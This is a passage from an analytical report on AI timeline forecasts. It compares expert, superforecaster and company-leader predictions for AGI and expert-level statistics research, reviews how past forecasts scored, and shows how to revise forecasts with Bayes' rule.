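Across LEAP's questions, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the pooled forecast's variance. For example, if each expert's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' mean dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the experts settled all their disagreements, it would fall only to 10 years.

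Forecasters can also agree closely on a median date while each remains very unsure when AGI will arrive. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, published its members' dates for AGI (Samotsvety, 2023). The dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving averaged 2041, with a standard deviation of only nine years. The dates for a 90% chance averaged 2164.

### The latest dates from different groups

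Many of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies or invest in them. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, is "AGI 2027" (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as expecting AGI "within the next couple years". It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks investors are betting a trillion dollars on a mistake.

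Ryan Greenblatt wrote the Redwood Research post on Anthropic and the earlier one on large software projects. He forecasts *AI R&D parity*, the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing everyone working on AI research than going back to 2020's AI. He also forecasts the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI. The public forecasting site Metaculus combines AGI forecasts from nearly 2,000 people.

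| Who | When stated | Milestone | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at least equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Greg Brockman | 2026 | AGI, for almost any intellectual task done on a computer | About 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
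| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | Early 2031 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | 2033 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About mid-2034 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
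| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP's AI experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| Gary Marcus | October 2025 | AGI | No date, but not close |

The dates span 71 years, but 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey, and the 56-year gap between them is mostly due to how its questions were worded. Without the FAOL date, the range is about 23 years.

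### Making the dates comparable

Two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone, assume the same conditions, give the same quantile, and were made at about the same time. Few pairs of published forecasts meet all four requirements.

Benaich's prediction fails the first test, because nobody can say what would count as AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World explains that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia, so a person could accept his claim and still expect milestone C in 2060.

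Headlines often leave out the quantile. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone who thinks this has only a 5% chance of happening could also say it may happen, so 2027 shouldn't be compared with anyone's median. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, now expect AGI between 2029 and 2032, but it gives no probability for that range. The range can't be Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which runs from 2027 to after 2050.

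LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, and without that assumption it is about 2057. The AI Futures Project's date assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. That date would also be later without its assumption, but nobody has published how much later.

The month a forecast was made matters because forecasters change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in about three months Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Comparing his old date with someone else's new one could make two people who agree appear more than a year apart.

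Converting a date for one milestone into a date for another is also risky. Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's typical wait between AI R&D parity and top-expert-dominating AI as about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035, but his medians for the two are about 3.5 years apart. Adding the typical wait to his median date for parity would therefore put top-expert-dominating AI in late 2032, instead of about mid-2034. The medians are further apart because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, pushing the later median back.

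Three pairs of forecasts match well enough to compare. One includes a date from Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who proposed the parity milestones.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 | 1 year |
| LEAP's superforecasters and AI experts | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 | 3 years |
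| Kokotajlo and Greenblatt | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | About mid-2034 | About 4 years |

Only LEAP's two groups answered exactly the same question in the same weeks. Greenblatt's forecasts exclude aggressive government action but account for ordinary regulation, which may partly explain why they differ from Kokotajlo's.

Comparing forecasts of the same event can also confirm that experts disagree. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's "powerful AI" as three abilities: automating AI research, automating the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and doing the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of them by July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%, and in late 2025 he gave the same event 6%, a difference of about 44 percentage points.

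The widest gap is between Greenblatt and LEAP's experts, though their milestones don't match exactly. Greenblatt's milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI because it has to equal the best experts and not just the 90th-percentile professional. LEAP also requires a cost limit and the panel's agreement, which might take a few years. Apart from those requirements, Greenblatt's median for LEAP's AGI should be no later than mid-2034, his date for the harder milestone. The experts' date is about 16 years later with LEAP's condition and 23 years later without it. Matching the milestones more exactly would probably widen the gap.

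Greenblatt's date is also one of the closest available to a forecast of when AI will match expert statisticians. His definition of top-expert-dominating AI includes beating the best human experts in any reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely. Statistics would be one of those fields, so his median for milestone C should be mid-2034 or earlier.

### Why forecasters still disagree

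The forecasts differ mainly because forecasters expect AI to improve at different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how long the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success would be by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. But the three groups expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively, so they nearly agreed about the coming months but expected very different growth afterwards. The experts expected the increase from 3.4 to eight hours to take more than three years. It would take about five months if task length doubled every four months, as the AI Futures Project assumes. If a difference that large lasted long enough, it could easily produce the gap between 2034 and 2057.

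Forecasters can choose different growth rates from the same data, depending on how much weight they give recent results. In January 2026 the best measured 50% time horizon was a little over five hours. It would reach about 19 hours in a year at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, and about 91 hours at the 89-day doubling time seen since 2024. Cotra noticed that growth might have sped up, but chose a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, close to the long-run trend. Someone who used only the recent rate would have forecast nearly four times as much.

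Company leaders need to raise money, which probably makes their dates somewhat earlier. But they also see unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily separate bias from knowledge. Among ordinary professionals, working in the industry seems to make little difference. *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, although the median expert expects much less progress than company leaders do. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt work for research groups that don't sell AI systems, and their dates are much closer to Brockman's than to LEAP's. Financial interest therefore can't be the main reason for early dates, though people known for an early or late forecast may be reluctant to abandon it.

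How respondents are selected has a clearer effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of people who chose to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The median in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 was 2042, so the two methods of recruitment produced dates about 12 years apart. Most people who volunteer for such a survey already find AI important, which makes them unrepresentative, but their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

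A lack of forecasting skill is a less convincing explanation. Superforecasters have the best general records, yet their LEAP median is only three years earlier than the experts'. People with strong records can also disagree widely. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament saw a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, while Samotsvety's forecasters, surveyed only months later, saw the same chance by about 2029 on the same definition. Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely, but they were also already more interested in it, and ChatGPT had appeared between the two surveys.

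Forecasters who expect early dates can also be skilled. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of its staff, including Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025. These three had agreed to be named, so colleagues who had not may have done worse. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts did. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology that grows exponentially.

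Forecasters also copy one another, which makes some groups look more certain than they should. Survey data suggested to Kokotajlo that AI's effect on programmers' speed was doubling about every three and a half months, once he had adjusted for one unusually strong model. He used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In his simple calculation, this moves the automated coder from late 2027 to spring 2028. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but their agreement then counts for less. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, their average is only as informative as that of

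n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Four people with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. Similar dates from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Cotra, who read and comment on each other's work, are therefore much weaker evidence than four separate studies would be.

### What economists disagree about

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured the sources of disagreement more formally in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days.

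Average forecasts differed much less between groups than individual forecasts did within them. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%. The middle half of economists' answers ran from 17% to 60%, and the middle half of AI experts' answers covered almost the same range. It is therefore hard to predict someone's forecast from whether they are an economist or an AI expert.

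Karger and colleagues then asked what drives disagreement about the economy. About 84% of the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3%. Disagreement about AI's effects mattered more in longer forecasts, reaching 40% of the variance for the share of people in the labour force in 2050.

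Economists may still disagree about AI's abilities despite these results. The 0.3% is tiny partly because they think even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement would change it by 1.3 points. Forecasts of the date of milestone C depend almost entirely on opinions about AI's abilities, so the study's main conclusion doesn't apply to them.

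Each scenario also covered several abilities at once, including research and robotics, so two people could give rapid progress the same chance while imagining AI with different abilities. The lowest option was "slow", in which AI already writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student. A firm sceptic and a moderate one might both choose it, which would hide part of their disagreement. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticises LEAP for offering only three scenarios in a similar question. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but people with extreme opinions about AI may still be over- or under-represented.

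### What a wide spread justifies

Greenblatt's forecast of 2034 and LEAP's of 2057 differ on whether fast growth will continue, as do the trend model and the slow model. A forecaster should estimate how likely that is rather than average the two dates. The midpoint is about 2045, but neither forecast gives any special reason to expect the milestone then.

The reasons for a view are a better guide to its weight than the number of experts who hold it, because that number depends on whom a survey invited and who replied. Early dates would look like the consensus in a survey of Epoch AI's volunteers, but they look like a minority view in LEAP's panel.

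Disagreement among experts does not justify ignoring one side. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A passenger who saw no reason to act because the experts disagreed would be making a serious mistake.

The same holds for the date of broadly expert-level AI. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance by mid-2034, while LEAP's answers imply roughly 13%. A reader who puts four-fifths of her weight on LEAP and one-fifth on Greenblatt would still get about a 20% chance by then. Reversing the weights would leave at least a 10% chance that it takes until after 2057. To rule out either the early or the late dates, she would need evidence strong enough to reduce the weight on one of the forecasts almost to zero, and nobody has such evidence about growth in the 2030s.

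### Whether views on statistics should be closer together

Forecasts for one field might vary less than forecasts for AGI. The date of AGI depends on the last occupation AI masters, and people disagree about which one that is and how long it will take. A forecaster who expects AI to be a poor manager until 2070 can still expect it to master statistics by 2040.

But asking about one field adds a source of disagreement, the time AI needs to get from a good professional's level to the top. Milestone C comes D − W years after LEAP's AGI, where D is the length of this last step and W is the time between AI reaching a good professional's level in statistics and in the slowest occupation. Suppose forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of 15 years for the AGI date, 10 years for W and 5 years for D. If the three are unrelated, the dates for milestone C have a standard deviation of about 19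 years, more than for AGI. Nobody has measured the correlation between AGI dates and W, but if it were 0.8, because late AGI dates mostly came from people who expect a long wait for the slowest occupation, the standard deviation for milestone C would fall to about 10 years.

The 2023 survey offers indirect evidence. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the 85th percentile answer was 20 years for retail sales, 50 for HLMI and 200 for FAOL. Very late dates are therefore rarer for retail sales, but that may only be because people expect AI to master the job sooner. When respondents instead estimated the chance by 2043, the middle 70% of answers for retail sales ran from 10% to 98%, a range at least as wide as for HLMI.

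Experts may disagree more about when AI will be able to do research than about when it will be able to do retail sales. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, compared with 30% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The same inconsistency appeared in 2016. Naming a particular expert occupation evidently made respondents more cautious, and naming statisticians could do the same.

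Expert views should be closest on milestone A, where AI is near the threshold and referees can check the proofs. They should differ more on milestone B and most on milestone C, since nobody has a good measure of research judgement. A survey could test this by asking the same AI researchers and statisticians about AGI and all three milestones, under the same conditions and with the same form of question. Until then, forecasters have no good reason to assume that experts would agree more closely about milestone C than about AGI.

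## Checking forecasts against past results and revising them

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then, but the people who made it usually made nearer-term forecasts too, many of which can now be checked. Most underestimated progress on tests, especially in mathematics. Forecasts about jobs and the economy have a more mixed record, and some predicted change too soon. A forecaster therefore has good reason to move milestone A earlier and a weaker reason to move milestone C.

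### How a near forecast tests a distant one

A forecaster who expects milestone C in 2050 because AI improves slowly should also expect modest scores on next year's tests. If the scores turn out much higher, her reason for choosing 2050 is weaker. This check works only if both forecasts depend on the same causes and she made the short-term one before anyone knew the result.

A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 tries. Forecasters therefore average a score over many questions, usually the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 2.3% to an event that happened scores 0.95, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

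The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows such a check because the same people made forecasts for the next few years and for the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to four results that AI later achieved. One was a gold-medal score in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The others were scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

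| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did badly, but the superforecasters did worse, because the experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

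The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than the AI experts did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with sceptical judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old video game quickly. The superforecasters' larger errors on the tests count somewhat against their later date. However, only nine AI experts gave a date, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on near questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good short-run record doesn't by itself show whose long-run views to trust.

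Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster who expects AI to depart from its trend within a few years should have a specific reason.

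### Forecasts of test scores since 2025

More recent forecasts were also often too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

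This was a clear miss, but the jump in ability may be smaller than it looks. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, and the four previous best models had already solved three between them. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI researchers did better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

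Todd is a LEAP panellist himself and includes his own mistakes:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

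Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, though it doubles the odds of a correct answer, much as a rise from 10% to 20% does. A forecaster who adds two more points each year will therefore soon be far too low. Todd's review is limited because some of his forecasts were informal and he chose which ones to discuss.

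The time-horizon result is the most useful check on LEAP's 2050 date for AGI, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel both questions in April and May 2026. Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is already higher than the experts' median for the end of the year, so the slow growth their answers imply looks doubtful.

The volunteers in a survey that Epoch AI describes did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters who follow AI closely can therefore predict a year ahead fairly well, though the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench were again too low.

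### The Millennium Prize question

The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.

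Experts think the claim is probably right, but nobody has officially confirmed it. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". OpenAI had published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem by a different argument from the paper's, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the claim.

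Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of the first half of one, on Yang–Mills theory, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of Lean through several checking programs, which accepted every step.

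Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. As of 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported doing so for the Riemann proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. The same was true of a new, stronger Navier–Stokes proof that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released on the same day. That proof also relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet published.

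LEAP's forecast on the Millennium problems may take years to score. LEAP (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports the two groups' median probabilities for 2030 as 20.4% and 20.5%. The question counts as a yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal published the Navier–Stokes proof in early 2027, Clay could accept it in early 2029. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, recognition came seven years after publication, and the same delay here would mean 2034. The official answer for 2030 could therefore be no even if AI solved the problem in 2026.

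These rules also affect what the 20% means. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027, almost entirely because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030. An expert who gave a low number may have expected AI to be slow, or may have expected only the Clay Institute to be slow. Todd says his own forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 was far too low, but if he was using LEAP's rules, that forecast will probably get an excellent Brier score.

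For statistics, the episode is strong evidence that AI could prove difficult theorems sooner than forecasters expected. It is weaker evidence about milestone C, because Claude supplied key steps but Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis, the kind of decision AI has had most trouble with. The proof may also contain a new idea of the kind that sceptics thought beyond AI, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well enough to tell.

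### Forecasts that came too early

Well-known predictions by people in the AI industry have often failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five by September and counted four as misses. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the most prominent predictions and decides for itself what counts as a miss, so its 20% success rate shows little about company leaders in general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did much better. In early 2025 he said his company might be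 a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and OpenAI announced its solution about 20 months later.

The scenario *AI 2027* has also run ahead of events. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that the world was moving about 65% as fast as their scenario, so two years of the story would take just over three. By October, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%, at which the same two years would take 27 to 34 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described what Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely to happen, which comes earlier than their median forecast.

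Forecasts on Metaculus have moved in both directions. Alexander's 2023 *Asterisk* article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, follows the site's easier question about general AI. The median began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could find, and fell again in April 2022 after Google published results from a larger model. A forecaster who had adopted the median at its later peak would have had to reverse most of the rise within about a year. This suggests that a shift of ten years or more in a crowd's median can be mostly noise.

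The milestones in AI Impacts' first survey have a mixed record too. Alexander checked 32 of them in 2023, often relying on judgement, and found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% intervals was that AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they had predicted and none came later. This count exaggerates their bias, because nearly all their predicted dates were still in the future in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. With 32 milestones, a calibrated group would expect about three at most to come that early. Some respondents also predicted things that had already happened, such as AI beating professional poker players,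 which they expected in 2027 but which happened in 2019.

Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable and give roughly the same number of years whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if the wait had stayed constant. A median near 2050 could partly reflect this habit, since 25 years sounds like a reasonable wait for a hard problem.

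### From tests to occupations

Forecasters can be wrong about AI's test results without being equally wrong about its effect on jobs. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of academic publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or national income by 2026, but they expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

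Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that a system can do very well on a test of reading scans without replacing anyone, because reading scans is only part of the job. The same could happen with tests of statistical work. Slow adoption by hospitals may also help explain why radiologists weren't replaced, but it doesn't affect milestones that concern capability.

Adjusting one forecast by the full error found in another can give a false result, as the survey of December 2024 shows. Respondents expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a problem of Millennium difficulty, but it took less than two, about a seventeenth as long. They also expected HLMI in 2042. Dividing the wait for HLMI by 17 moves that forecast to the end of 2025, when machines still couldn't do every task better than people.

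A forecaster can instead carry over part of the error. Suppose people overestimated the wait for test results by a factor of k, and a share s of that error, from 0 to 1, also applies to milestone C. Then

corrected wait = original wait ÷ k^s

Todd expected a near-perfect score on FrontierMath in about four to five years, and it took one, which suggests k = 4. A median forecast of 2050, 24 years after 2026, then moves to 2032 if s = 1 or 2038 if s = 0.5, and stays at 2050 if s = 0. Nobody has measured s, but it should be close to 1 for milestone A, which is much like a test, lower for milestone B, and lowest for milestone C, because no test yet measures the choice of problem well.

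### A worked revision

A cleaner way to use new evidence is to ask how likely each rival model made it. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to an early model, in which AI's measured trend carries over to research, and 60% to a late one, in which judgement improves slowly. She is waiting for AI to take the test for milestone B, in which it competes with leading statisticians on thirty vague briefs. She thinks AI has a 70% chance of passing by a given date under the early model and a 20% chance under the late one. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives

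P(early | pass) = (0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 70%

With the log-normal curves used earlier for the trend and slow models, this change moves the median for milestone C from about 2038 to 2031. The upper end of the 90% interval moves from about 2099 to 2078, and it stays that late because the slow model keeps 30% of the weight.

If AI fails, the early model's weight should fall to 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 20%. She gives AI a 40% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, so her average weight after the test is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, the same as before the test. A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. AI Impacts' median forecast for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the three surveys since the first. That could be chance, but it may mean respondents revised too little each time.

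The calculation is easy to misuse. The 40% must not already include the evidence, so someone who chose it after reading about the Riemann proof can't count the proof again. She should also write down the 70% and 20% before she sees the result, because afterwards almost anything can seem to fit the model she prefers. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of those two numbers, so 7% and 2% would also raise the 40% to 70%. But a result so unlikely under both models would be a reason to look for a third.

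### Three results that would separate the models

Another success at proving stated theorems would hardly help to choose between the models, because both now give it a high probability. If the early model gives it a 95% chance and the late one 90%, a success raises the early model's weight only from 40% to 41%. The useful tests involve judgement, where the models' predictions differ.

**Choosing the next step, by the end of 2027.** Statistics research groups would record 200 decisions, each between two directions for a project, and pursue both directions far enough to learn which was better. An AI system and outside specialists would each choose a direction using only what the group knew at the time. The AI would pass if it picked the better direction at least as often as the specialists. With 200 decisions, each success rate has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way,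 so the test would detect a large gap but not a small one.

**Answering vague briefs, by the end of 2028.** This is the milestone B test from the calculation above.

In this test, an AI system would choose ten research problems and write a paper on each for a leading statistics journal. The organisers would register all ten papers beforehand so that nobody could hide rejections, and editors would agree not to tell referees who wrote the papers. The system would pass if journals accepted at least five by the end of 2029. A system that wrote mediocre papers, each with a 20% chance of acceptance, would pass only about 3% of the time.

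The probabilities below are illustrative, and each row starts again from a weight of 40% on the early model.

| Test | Chance of a pass, early model | Chance of a pass, late model | Early model's weight after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, 2027 | 60% | 25% | 62% | 26% |
| Vague briefs, 2028 | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Own problems, 2029 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% |

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the results together as if the tests were independent. If they were, and AI passed the first two, the early model's weight would rise to 85%. But both tests involve judgement, so a pass on the first makes a pass on the second more likely, even under the late model. If the chance of passing the second became 80% under the early model and 40% under the late one, the early model's weight would rise to 76%.

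All three tests need money, editors or busy experts, so some may never take place. If nobody runs a test by its date, the forecaster should leave her weights unchanged, because AI hasn't failed the test.
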